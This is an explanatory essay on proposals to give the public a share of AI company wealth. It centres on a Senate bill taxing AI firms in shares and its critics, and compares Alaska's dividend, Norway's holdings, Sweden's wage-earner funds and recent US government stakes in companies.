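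The alternative is to make the companies pay dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same amount per share, so for the fund to get $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion. Investors planned to put about that much into the whole AI industry in 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure quoted in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For now, the public could get $1,000 per person a year or keep half of the votes, but probably not both. That would change if AI became as profitable as its investors hope.

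### Why tax in shares

The idea behind the bill comes from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who in their 2025 law review article, *Sharing the Algorithm*, reject the assumption that people have to pay taxes in cash. Some American towns already let older residents work off part of their property tax. The professors recount in an essay for the LPE Project that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay.

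Like Altman in 2021, the professors want a tax that can collect from a company with no profits. If investors valued a loss-making company at $1 trillion, a 50% tax paid in shares would bring in $500 billion in stock at once. The tax would also reach tax-exempt organizations and profits from foreign sales, which income taxes often miss.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also see ownership as a way to govern AI. A director sees internal documents and can object to a decision beforehand, while a regulator usually learns about it from outside and acts after something has gone wrong. They want the tax to work alongside regulation and income taxes.

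They expect shareholders to sue. One claim would be that the Fifth Amendment obliges the government to pay for the shares, which would defeat the purpose of the levy. Another would be that the levy is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill describes the levy as an excise on AI activity, presumably to avoid that rule. The Maryland case helps with the form of payment but hardly settles the other questions, because the state took only a tenth of each packer's shells.

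#### Why not accept a donation

Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call OpenAI's reported offer a mistake. They argue that a company that volunteers its shares will want something in return, and that the public may never learn what. They expect private negotiations to produce nonvoting shares or a revenue-sharing contract, which this administration or the next could cancel without public debate. A statute would apply the same terms to every company and make the commission's votes public.

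This argument is persuasive about who sets the terms but less persuasive about permanence, since a later Congress could sell the shares or return them. Congress would at least have to do so in public, against the wishes of people who had been receiving payments.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest that AI companies might prefer a law to dealing with a president who makes demands one company at a time. Their example is the government order that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model abruptly. Companies would surely value clearer rules, but an ordinary licensing law could provide them without making shareholders give up half their stock.

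### A wealth fund or a group of state companies

Bruenig supports the bill but thinks "sovereign wealth fund" is the wrong name for what it creates. A wealth fund usually invests in many companies for a financial return. When a government holds half of a few chosen companies, partly to direct them, those companies are part-owned state enterprises. Norway's wealth fund invests widely, while the state separately holds 67% of the energy company Equinor and about 54% of the telecommunications company Telenor.

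Ritz (2026), of the centrist Progressive Policy Institute, notices the same thing in *Liberals Must Oppose Nationalizing AI* and rejects the plan because it would give the government the power to dictate what companies do. Bruenig wants the government to have that power. Because they disagree about public control, a better name for the fund would not resolve the dispute.

The two kinds of holding also differ in risk. If AI shares collapsed, a fund that owned a little of every company would lose only part of its value, whereas this one could lose most of it. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses, since the government would have paid nothing for the shares. The Treasury would be no worse off than before the tax, but the losses would hurt people who had come to rely on $1,000 a year.

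Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, whose objections appear in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, points to another departure from the usual model. Norway and Alaska financed their funds from resources that their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because the public made the material it learned from. But writing is unlike oil, because an author still has the book after a company trains on it. Authors may well deserve payment, and Sanders gives good reasons for it, but neither his essay nor the bill explains why the right amount is half.

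### Whether an owner would regulate weakly

OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake already raised the worry that a government would go easy on companies it partly owned, and a 50% stake makes that worry more serious. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, written ten days before the senator introduced his bill, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) expect public ownership to push officials toward lighter rules, weaker competition and careless adoption of AI. They argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, and that American public pension funds put returns ahead of steering the companies they own.

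They would pursue revenue and influence separately. A tax on data centers' energy use, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, would raise money. Governments would seek influence by building their own models and making private companies compete with them. Switzerland has made a start with Apertus, a public model trained on appropriately licensed data, though it falls well short of the leading commercial systems.

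Bruenig replies that critics of state ownership contradict one another, since some expect the state to chase profits while others expect it to ignore them. He argues that whether a state-owned company pursues profit depends on what the officials want. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, makes money, and the Postal Service accepts losses to serve everyone. He adds that an owner can intervene in a single decision within days, while a new regulation may take years. That speed could be an advantage in an industry that changes as fast as AI.

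The bill partly answers the objection by requiring the fund's directors to put safety and workers ahead of returns. But Congress would also depend on the fund. If a strict safety law cut the value of the fund's shares by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment to each person would fall by about $100. Voters would notice the smaller payment more readily than the law's success in preventing a disaster.

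The alternative has a milder version of the same problem, because a government that taxes data centers also collects more when the industry grows. Paying out a fixed sum per person instead of a percentage of market value would reduce the conflict under either plan, at least from year to year.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two labs if private investors abandon them, so that their models can serve democratic values instead of profit. Their objection to public ownership applies mainly to a state that shares ownership with private investors and comes to want what those investors want.

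### Whether it would hand power to the president

Dean Baker, an economist at the left-leaning CEPR, objects that the shares would give Donald Trump "yet more power to steer the development of AI". He expects the money to go to Trump's donors and friends, and safety to suffer. He argues that the commission's independence would not prevent this, because the Supreme Court has let the president put anyone he wants in charge of any agency except the Federal Reserve.

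Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the commission is modeled on the Federal Reserve. Under the bill, a president could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If Baker is right about the Court, that protection would probably fail, and a president could dismiss commissioners over their votes. The nomination lists are also a weak safeguard, since a president whose party led both chambers would choose from names that allies had picked. The limit of four members per party would still help.

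Bruenig answered an earlier version of Baker's argument by pointing out how much power Trump already has over companies the government doesn't own. Baker had complained about pressure on the broadcaster CBS, in which the government has no stake. Trump had also shut down Anthropic's most advanced model, though the government owned no shares in the company. But Bruenig finds that Trump has done little with the enterprises the government does own. His most notable act at the Tennessee Valley Authority was to stop it from outsourcing some technology jobs.

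That record is only partly reassuring. A president has little to gain from meddling with a power company in Tennessee, but a company whose chatbot talks with hundreds of millions of people, and may know a good deal about each of them, would be a far more tempting target. Presidents can already bully companies from outside, but that is a poor reason to let them do it from inside, where the public might never hear of it.

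Under Baker's own plan, every corporation would give the government non-voting shares in place of the corporate income tax. At the current tax rate, the government would hold 21% and receive the same dividends and buybacks as other shareholders. A company could no longer reduce its tax by hiding profits from the tax office, because it would have to hide them from its own shareholders as well. The plan covers all industries and gives Trump no votes, but it leaves control of the companies unchanged.

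Avi-Yonah, by contrast, would make control the main purpose. The government would hold a "golden share", a single share with special powers such as a veto over certain decisions, or would regulate AI companies as public utilities, as American states did with railroads and electricity. This approach would avoid the problem of selling shares for cash, because a golden share does not have to be large, but it would also do little to spread the wealth.

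### The effect on investment

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* presents the center-right objections. It argues that companies would compete for political favor instead of customers, and that officials would protect the firms they partly owned from new rivals. One commission would also choose directors for competing companies and give them identical instructions. American antitrust law generally forbids the same person from serving on the boards of two competitors, because the companies might coordinate. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the directors have the same goals.

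Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that nobody can know how the tax would affect investment, but they think AI is lucrative enough to withstand it. That may be true of existing companies, since a one-time tax on shares cannot undo investments already made.

A less noticed part of the bill poses the bigger threat to investment. Whenever a company issues more stock after paying the initial tax, it must give the fund an equal number of new shares for free. This keeps the fund's stake at half, while private owners bear the whole cost of raising money.

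Suppose a firm is worth $2,000 after the tax, and the fund and the private owners each hold $1,000. The firm sells $200 of stock to build a data center that adds $300 to its value, bringing it to $2,300. The fund's half is now worth $1,150. The new investors hold the $200 they paid for, which leaves the original private owners with $950. They have lost $50, even though the data center is worth one and a half times its cost. They would break even only if the data center were worth $400, twice its cost.

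The problem disappears if the firm pays from profits or borrows, since it then issues no stock. A profitable chipmaker could do this easily, but a lab that loses money and depends on selling shares would have to borrow more or build less. If OpenAI had raised its $122 billion in March 2026 under this rule, its private owners would have lost $61 billion unless the money earned more than it cost. Giving employees stock also triggers the tax.

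Congress could fix this without giving up the initial stake. The fund could use public money to pay for its half of each new issue. Or it could accept dilution when a company sells shares for cash at a fair price, though this would eventually leave it with less than half. Either would do less damage than making investors pay for the government's shares every time a company grows.

New companies face a related problem, because they would owe half their stock once their AI revenue passed $200 million. People who fund startups rely on a few big successes to pay for many failures. If one investment in ten returns twenty times the money and the rest return nothing, the investor doubles their money. Losing half of the winning stake would leave them with only what they put in. Some startups would probably sell themselves, stay small or begin in another country. The bill has rules against moving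 abroad to escape, but they apply to companies that already exist in America.

### The dispute among socialists

Socialists disagree about whether the bill is a step toward public ownership or a way to avoid it. Evan Blake rejected it outright on the World Socialist Web Site before Sanders published the text. Blake argued that the same executives would run the companies for profit, with the state as a "junior partner". A government with half the shares would also have a strong reason to rescue the companies if their valuations collapsed.

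The bill's text weakens some of Blake's argument. The fund would be an equal owner, and in a company with many small shareholders it might be the dominant owner. Its directors would have to consider workers before returns. The bill also forbids the fund to spend money on rescuing AI companies, though Congress could pay for a bailout with other money. Blake's point about the profit motive is stronger, because private investors would still own half and want a return, and a payment tied to market value would give the public the same interest.

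Blake objects more fundamentally to the American state, which he says already uses AI for war and surveillance, so government ownership of all the shares would not satisfy him either. He wants workers to expropriate the technology companies and run them as public utilities, with shorter hours and no loss of jobs or pay. Workers' Voice (2026), another socialist publication, objects more simply that Sanders promises the rich "continued ownership of half of the wealth". This is hard to answer because the bill itself includes a finding that a small number of oligarchs are essentially stealing other people's creative work. Sanders can reply that investors also paid for the computers, and that half is far more than anyone else in Congress has proposed.

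Dustin Guastella's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* supports the bill, arguing that the public built AI and should own it. If the industry collapses and taxpayers have to save it, Guastella wants the government to nationalize the companies instead of returning them to private owners the way it returned banks after 2008. Ben Burgis also welcomes the half stake in *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (Jacobin, 2026), and thinks there is a strong case for going further. He argues that if technology executives are right that their products will destroy people's livelihoods, they can hardly complain that partial nationalization is unfair.

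Guastella and Burgis both use "nationalizing" for a plan that would leave half of each company with private investors. The word usually means that the state takes over a whole company or a controlling part of it, so they are defending two different things under one name, and the arguments for one don't always apply to the other. For example, a state that owned everything wouldn't have to satisfy private investors, but it would have to fund all the new data centers itself.

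#### Who should decide

Cecilia Rikap accepts the 50% tax as reasonable compensation, but argues in Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* that humanity deserves control as well as a share of the profits, because AI companies trained their models on creative work from all over the world. She calls American nationalization a "nationalist trap" because it would take material from everyone and give the benefits to one country. She proposes international democratic control through new public institutions.

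Sanders's own argument makes this a serious problem for him. If people deserve payment for what they wrote, a Nigerian novelist has as good a claim as an American one, yet only the American would get $1,000. A windfall clause is better in this respect, since it aims to benefit all of humanity. But Rikap's alternative needs governments to agree on an institution that could control companies in the United States, and the US government would have little reason to accept it.

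Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* takes up Rikap's point that ownership is not the same as control. It argues that the people most affected by AI should decide how companies develop and use it, and that workers facing automation may be the largest such group. It opposes leaving these decisions to elected officials because Trump also favors a public stake and, it argues, nationalization under his administration would deepen AI's worst harms. The bill falls far short of letting workers decide, since it reserves only one of the seven seats on its commission for a representative of labor, and the Senate majority leader would draw up the list of candidates.

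Other socialists think changing the owner would not solve the problem. The Jacobin article against nationalizing AI argues that workers can bargain for better pay because they know things their employers need, and that investors fund AI to obtain that knowledge more cheaply. A publicly owned company that sold the same product would weaken workers in the same way. *Nationalization* (Case, 2026), on the Communist Party USA's website, also says nationalization is not the solution.

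The objection is strongest against a fund that needs AI companies to be profitable. A fully public company could choose to develop tools that help nurses or teachers instead of replacing them. But private or foreign competitors could still sell employers tools that replace them.

#### Purpose trusts

Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes putting AI under purpose trusts, so that social ownership does not depend on the government. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, such as a family's children, while a purpose trust holds it for a stated aim. Its trustees must use the property to pursue that aim. One trust might direct its company toward medical research and another toward education, so no single authority would decide what AI is for.

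Putting a company under a trust ends private ownership only if no private investor keeps a claim to the profits. The family that owned the clothing company Patagonia did this in 2022 by giving all the voting stock to a purpose trust and the rest to a nonprofit that funds environmental work. Anthropic set up a purpose trust in 2023 with the power to elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority, but investors kept their shares and their right to the profits.

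Trusts would avoid Baker's worry about the president, but someone has to write their aims and choose the trustees. Founders may keep much of their influence if they do this themselves, while leaving it to Congress would make the trusts political again. OpenAI's nonprofit had a public purpose too, but gave up its claim to the profits above the cap. Outsiders would need the power to enforce a trust's aims in court, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California can for charities.

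#### Which plans preserve private property

The proposals differ in how far they escape the charge of preserving private ownership. The table shows what each would leave with existing owners.

| Proposal | Shares left with existing owners | Who would control the companies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported offer | 95% | Those who control them now |
| Baker's non-voting shares, at the current tax rate | 79% | Those who control them now |
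| Sanders's bill | 50% | Private shareholders and the commission |
| Nationalization of whole companies | None | The government |
| Blake's expropriation | None | Workers |
| Purpose trusts that hold all the shares | None | Trustees |

OpenAI's offer and Baker's plan clearly preserve private property, and the last three proposals clearly do not. Rikap's plan for international control would not preserve it either if it extended to the profits. Sanders's bill falls in between. It would end private investors' exclusive control, and the public would own its half outright instead of relying on a promise. But investors would keep a permanent claim to half of all future profits, and neither side could be sure of winning when the two disagreed.

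Giving workers a say in a company does not necessarily change who owns it. In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board of most companies with more than 2,000 workers, but shareholders keep the profits and can usually break a tie. A similar rule for AI companies would address the complaint about control but leave the profits with shareholders. The movement against AI cannot be accused of buying acceptance with payments, because it offers none. But it does not propose a new owner either, so any AI business that survived its opposition could stay in private hands.

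### The bill's prospects

The Senate referred the bill, S. 4825, to the Finance Committee on June 18. It had one sponsor and had not moved further when BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) last recorded its status in the summer. It appears to have had no vote or hearing between then and early December. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, although the general idea of sharing AI profits had supporters in the industry. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

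## What Alaska, Norway, Sweden and recent US stakes show

Governments already hold trillions of dollars of company shares for their citizens. Their experience gives some evidence on whether sharing the income from capital protects private ownership or weakens it. The table shows what the public gained in the best-known cases. Sweden has two rows because the plan its unions adopted in 1976 differed greatly from the law its parliament passed in 1983.

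| Case | Income | Shares | Control of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's Permanent Fund | Yearly payments to residents, and money for the state budget | Small stakes worldwide | Almost none |
| Norway's foreign fund | Money for the state budget | About 1.5% of the world's listed shares | Votes, but at most 10% in any company |
| Norway's domestic holdings | Dividends for the state | A third to two-thirds of several large companies | A majority or a veto |
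| Sweden's union plan of 1976 (never law) | Dividends for workers' education and culture | A stake that grows without limit | A majority within decades |
| Sweden's wage-earner funds, 1984–1990 | Money for pensions | Under 3% of the stock market | Almost none |
| US stake in Intel, since 2025 | Gains for the federal government | About 10% | Almost none |
| US golden share in U.S. Steel, since 2025 | None | One special share | Vetoes over some decisions |

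### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's government owns most of the land that the state's oil comes from, and companies pay it royalties for what they extract. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to save at least a quarter of those royalties in the Permanent Fund. The first deposit, in 1977, was $734,000. By June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion in investments around the world, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026).

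Each year the state can take out 5% of the fund's average value over five of the previous six fiscal years. In fiscal 2026 that came to $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators could spend as they chose.

Alaska has paid part of the money directly to residents as a yearly dividend since 1982, with a peak of more than $3,200 in 2022 (Schena, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, 2026). In 2026, nearly 600,000 people qualified for a $1,000 dividend and $200 toward energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The $1,000 dividends cost about $600 million, a sixth of what the state took from the fund.

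#### Work and poverty

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether the dividend made people work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states whose job markets had resembled Alaska's before 1982. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points, a relative increase of about 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, while the money others spent in local shops and restaurants created new jobs.

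Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans a year out of poverty. They subtracted the dividend from household incomes and counted how many more people would have fallen below the poverty line. This method assumes that people would have earned the same without the dividend, an assumption the employment study makes fairly plausible.

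Both findings are encouraging, but they concern a payment of one or two thousand dollars in a state where most adults have jobs. They are weak evidence of what people would do with a payment large enough to live on.

#### Taxes, services and oil

Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. When oil revenue falls, legislators have to cut services, cut the dividend or bring back a tax that most residents have never paid.

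For a long time the dividend was the safest of the three. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators could set the amount annually, regardless of the formula in state law. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won the 2018 election after promising much larger dividends. In 2019 he vetoed hundreds of millions of dollars of spending, including a large part of the state university's funding.

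Cutting the dividend hurts poorer families most. A cut of $1,000 per person takes $4,000 from a family of four, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 1% of a $400,000 income. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, points out that most families have little other income from capital. Middle-income US households averaged about $1,300 from interest, dividends, rent and other property in 2024, while a family of four in Alaska got $4,800 from the state in 2026.

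Oil still affects Alaska's budget directly. In September 2026 the state announced $115 million for schools from surplus oil revenue, after a war raised oil prices (Smith, 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*).

Oil companies had little reason to fight Alaska's fund, since it was funded from royalties they already owed, but they did fight higher taxes. In 2020 they paid for a campaign against a ballot measure to raise taxes on the largest oil fields, and about 58% of voters rejected the measure. The dividend probably explains little of that result, so the vote is weak evidence that payments to the public protect private owners. The fund's income comes mainly from investments outside Alaska, so a tax on local oil would hardly have threatened the dividend. Voters also had jobs in the industry to consider.

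Alaska somewhat better supports the claim that a payment can dominate debate. Alaskans have argued for decades over how to divide the public's oil money and much less over whether the public should run the oil fields. But public ownership of oil companies isn't a major issue in other American states either, so the dividend may have had no effect on the debate.

### Norway's two kinds of public ownership

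Norway also began with oil that belonged to the public. The government claimed the seabed in the 1960s and founded the state oil company Statoil (now Equinor) in 1972. It takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and owns direct stakes in many oil fields. Oil companies objected to the taxes but kept drilling.

The surplus goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, now worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $357,000 for each Norwegian. The fund invests only abroad, partly because spending so much money at home would raise prices and strengthen the currency, making it harder for other Norwegian exporters to compete.

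A rule from 2001 lets the government spend about 3% of the fund's value in a normal year (4% until 2017) and more in a recession. The fund can support this spending forever if it earns 3% a year after inflation. Three percent of the fund is now $60 billion, or about $10,700 per person. Norwegians receive it through public services and lower taxes rather than as a check.

At home, the Norwegian state holds shares directly. Besides its majority stakes in Equinor and Telenor, it owns about a third each of the bank DNB and the aluminum producer Norsk Hydro. A third is enough to block changes to a company's articles of association, which need a two-thirds vote.

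#### How the fund uses its votes

The foreign fund can't own more than 10% of the votes in any company and usually owns one or two percent. It votes at nearly all shareholder meetings and publishes its decisions in advance. In November 2025 it opposed Tesla's pay package for Elon Musk, worth up to $1 trillion, but shareholders approved it with more than 75% of the votes.

Norway's fund can also exclude companies from its investments. An ethics council recommends exclusions, for example over serious human rights abuses, and the central bank decides. The fund avoids tobacco producers and companies that depend heavily on coal.

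In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed these rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in the biggest American technology companies, which make up a large part of its value. This is some of the best evidence that public shareholding can make a government more protective of private companies, because legislators loosened the conditions on ownership when applying them could have become very expensive.

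#### Socialized wealth or budget discipline

Socialists such as Matt Bruenig cite Norway as proof that a democratic state can own much of a rich country's wealth. Others admire Norway for keeping politicians away from the money. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, which opposes the Sanders bill, many people regard Norway's sovereign wealth fund as the best governed in the world, though it still faces disputes over which companies to exclude and how to use its ownership rights.

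Both descriptions are accurate. Norwegians own the wealth in common, but the spending rule limits how quickly they can use it. The fund's small foreign stakes don't change who runs Norwegian companies, so the domestic holdings are better evidence for socialists.

Norway has had a stable mix of public and private ownership for decades, though, with no steady shift toward public ownership. Parliament opened Statoil to private investors in 2001, and governments of the left and right have since kept large stakes in the main state-controlled companies.

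### Sweden's plan to buy out owners with their own profits

LO, Sweden's main blue-collar union confederation, tried to win similar pay for similar work at every company, however profitable. Suppose one firm could afford to pay $30 an hour and another only $20. If both paid $22, the weaker firm would have to improve or close, while the stronger one would keep $8 an hour that its workers could have won. The policy helped low-paid workers, but it also made the owners of the most profitable companies richer.

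LO asked its economist Rudolf Meidner to find a solution. In *Employee Investment Funds*, Meidner (1978) wrote that the plan aimed to support the wage policy, counter the concentration of wealth, and give employees more influence over the economy. *The Meidner Plan for Socialism* (Bruenig, 2016) describes the extra profits as an opportunity for socialists, because the money could pay for a change of ownership.

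The demand came from one of the world's most successful labor movements, after Sweden's Social Democrats had governed for more than four decades and built a generous welfare state. This suggests that workers can still care about ownership when they have good wages and benefits. In Sweden, wage restraint had made the question of ownership more urgent.

#### How long the change would take

Every year, each large company would keep its cash but issue new voting shares worth 20% of its pretax profit and give them to funds that workers owned collectively. Meidner and his coauthor Anna Hedborg proposed setting the size threshold for companies at 50 to 100 employees. Workers couldn't sell the shares, and the dividends would pay for things like education and research.

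Let r be the company's yearly profit as a share of the value of its assets. New shares worth 20% of profit then add 0.2r to the existing total each year, so after n years

fund's stake = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2r)^n

At a profit rate of 10%, the number of shares grows by 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years, at which point the fund owns half. At 20%, it grows by 4% a year and doubles in about 18 years. LO's own estimates, which Ikebe (2022) reproduces in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, were similar.

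| Profit rate | Years until the fund owns half, by the formula | LO's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 52% after 75 years |
| 10% | 35 | 49% after 35 years |
| 15% | 23 | 50% after 25 years |
| 20% | 18 | 52% after 20 years |

Workers would gain control of the most profitable companies first. Unlike Altman's levy on market value, the plan would collect nothing from an AI lab that was losing money, no matter how valuable the lab became.

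As under Altman's levy, private owners could keep getting richer. If a company earned 10% a year and reinvested all of it, its value would rise 28-fold in 35 years. By then the original owners would have only half of the company and could lose control of it, but their half would be worth 14 times what they started with.

Local workers would vote the shares at first. Once a fund had a large enough stake, boards appointed by the national unions would vote them instead, according to OnLabor. Under one projection, Volvo employees would have gained effective control in five years and a majority within 20.

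#### Objections from the left

Some objections to windfall clauses and dividends also came up in this debate, although the Swedish plan would have transferred control. The West German metalworkers' union rejected similar profit-sharing plans in 1972 because it expected them to tie workers to their employers' interests and weaken the fight for higher wages. *Sweden's 'radical' Meidner plan was a defeat of the workers*, an article in the Australian socialist newspaper Red Flag, criticizes Meidner for assuming that workers' interests could be compatible with the pursuit of profit.

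That criticism applies most to a fund with a small stake, whose members share in the profits but can't change how the company earns them. A majority owner could accept lower profits to make work safer or less tedious, although its companies would still have to compete with others.

### How the Swedish plan failed

LO's congress adopted the plan in June 1976. Three months later the Social Democrats lost an election for the first time in 44 years. A 1978 compromise weakened the plan, but the party's board rejected even the weaker version. Kjell-Olof Feldt, who later became finance minister, then led work on a different plan, in which companies would pay cash and the funds would buy shares on the stock market.

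Swedish employers had proposed voluntary profit sharing in 1976 as a counteroffer, with individual workers owning the shares. By the early 1980s they opposed wage-earner funds of any kind. Their spending on the campaign against the funds rose from a planned 1.4 million kronor in 1978 to around 60 million in 1982, more than all the parties together spent on that year's election. On October 4, 1983, about 75,000 people marched through Stockholm against the funds.

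According to Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025), "terrified elites dismantled" the original plan. Ikebe blames the Social Democrats' own leaders, who had built the welfare state on a mixed economy and didn't want to replace it. The dates support Ikebe, because most of the employers' campaign came after the party had abandoned the plan for majority ownership. The sharpest fall in public support came even later. Among Swedes with a view on union-run funds, opponents led supporters by 13 percentage points in 1979 and by 39 points in 1982.

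But employers may have influenced the party without a large campaign. The first wave of opposition began in April 1978, two months before the party's board rejected the compromise. The leaders also knew that jobs and tax revenue depended on private investment, so they had reason to worry about how owners would react. Ikebe argues elsewhere in the same work that governments in capitalist countries are always under this kind of pressure.

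#### A small fund with few defenders

Parliament passed the weakened version in December 1983 by 164 votes to 158. During the debate a photographer caught Feldt writing a rude poem about the funds he was defending.

The law created five funds and stopped contributions after seven years. Each fund could own at most 8% of any company, so the five together could own at most 40%. By 1990 they had accumulated about 15 billion kronor, in a stock market worth about 550 billion. On average they held 1–3% of the votes in listed companies.

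Union nominees had a majority on each fund's board, but the funds invested much like other investment funds. They earned about 15% a year and bought shares in state companies that the government was privatizing. Feldt's version was a profit-sharing plan meant to support private business. He had presented the funds as a way to get workers to accept lower wage increases so that companies could invest more.

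Sweden's wage-earner funds didn't satisfy private business, and they gave workers little reason to defend them. In 1981 the president of the metalworkers' union had asked for a direct payment to each worker, but the funds sent their returns to the pension system. When contributions ended in 1990, hardly anyone asked to extend them. A center-right government took office in 1991 and dissolved the funds the next year, giving most of the money to scientific research and much of the rest to a new pension fund.

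Comparing Alaska with Sweden suggests that direct payments help a fund survive. Alaskans would notice if their dividend disappeared, while most Swedes saw no personal loss when Sweden abolished its wage-earner funds. But the dividend is only part of the explanation, because Alaska's legislators have still cut it, and the state constitution also protects the fund's principal.

### What Washington has done with its shares

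Congress once deliberately avoided owning private companies. The 1935 Social Security Act was supposed to build up a large reserve, and officials discussed investing it in stocks. According to the Hoover Institution's essay, business groups and the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg warned that this would give Washington too much power over business. Many New Deal supporters shared the concern, and Congress limited the reserve to government bonds.

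After the 2008 financial crash, the US government took a stake of about 61% in General Motors as part of a rescue program, and it sold its last shares in 2013. Congress had given the program its own inspector general and an oversight panel.

The stakes the US government has taken since 2025 have had no comparable oversight. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counts 37 deals worth $27.6 billion announced by July 30, 2026. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) found no official list of these deals and found that only one of the agencies involved had clear legal authority to own shares.

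#### Intel

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, nearly five times as much. That is about $123 per American, almost the same as the per-person value of the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered. Nobody received a payment, and according to Roytburg the gain appears in no budget document.

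The public gained a valuable stake in Intel, but the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also gave up its rights to share in certain profits and to reclaim money under an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

Court filings suggest that Intel's management had little choice about the government's 10% stake, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). The filings come from a lawsuit that Intel shareholder Richard Paisner brought against the board and the Commerce Department in April 2026. A judge will hear the case on December 10 (Stan, *'Rejection will have consequences'*, 2026).

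The plaintiffs argue that the government had no right to demand shares in return for the grants. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026) welcomes the suit because Congress has failed to challenge the administration. If the shareholders win, a president will find it harder to get a stake in an AI company by threatening to withhold money. The case would matter less for a stake that Congress authorized or that a company gave freely.

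#### U.S. Steel and MP Materials

The government's golden share in U.S. Steel is nearly the opposite of its Intel stake. According to the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*, the share lets the government veto certain decisions but carries no ordinary claim to profits. The government obtained it in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company.

That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that the president would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company dropped it. The share pays no dividend, but it changed a company's behavior more than $42 billion of Intel stock is known to have done. The veto helped workers in Granite City, but it also gave one administration power over a business decision without a public vote.

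The Pentagon's 2025 deal with MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, shows how a government can own part of a company and also protect its income. The Pentagon invested $400 million in stock and guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's products for ten years. The deal was meant to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, so the stake probably didn't cause the guarantee. Still, the government's shares now benefit from the price it guarantees.

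#### Whether the stakes have satisfied the public

These deals have not ended calls for more public ownership. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Schena. The same month, Vice President Vance suggested the White House would support government stakes in AI companies.

The survey is weak evidence against the idea that small stakes calm people down, because most Americans have received nothing from the Intel deal and may not have heard of it. But it shows that many people will support a much larger transfer while the government already owns shares in private companies. Fortune's *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (2026) reported that market strategists also saw political risk in the stakes and expected more scrutiny of them from Washington and the courts.

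### Pension funds that already own AI companies

Many teachers, firefighters and other public employees already have an indirect stake in AI companies through their pensions. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic long before any national wealth fund exists.

Pension plans usually invest in young companies through venture capital funds, whose managers choose the companies and vote the shares. Suppose a plan provides $10 million of a $100 million fund, and the fund's shares in an AI company grow to $1 billion. If the managers keep 20% of the $900 million profit, the plan gets back $82 million.

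A retired teacher may never learn that the pension plan owned part of Anthropic, and doesn't necessarily receive any of the gain. Most public pension plans promise a fixed benefit, so a windfall mainly reduces what taxpayers and current employees have to contribute later.

By the 1970s, American pension plans owned up to a quarter of the country's company shares, and in 1976 the management writer Peter Drucker called the United States the "first socialist country" for that reason. Ikebe objects that workers have almost no say over how the plans vote their shares, and that American law requires trustees to seek financial returns for members. Half a century of indirect ownership has not given workers control of American companies, which is strong evidence that such ownership doesn't lead to control on its own.

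### Why most of the funds never gained control

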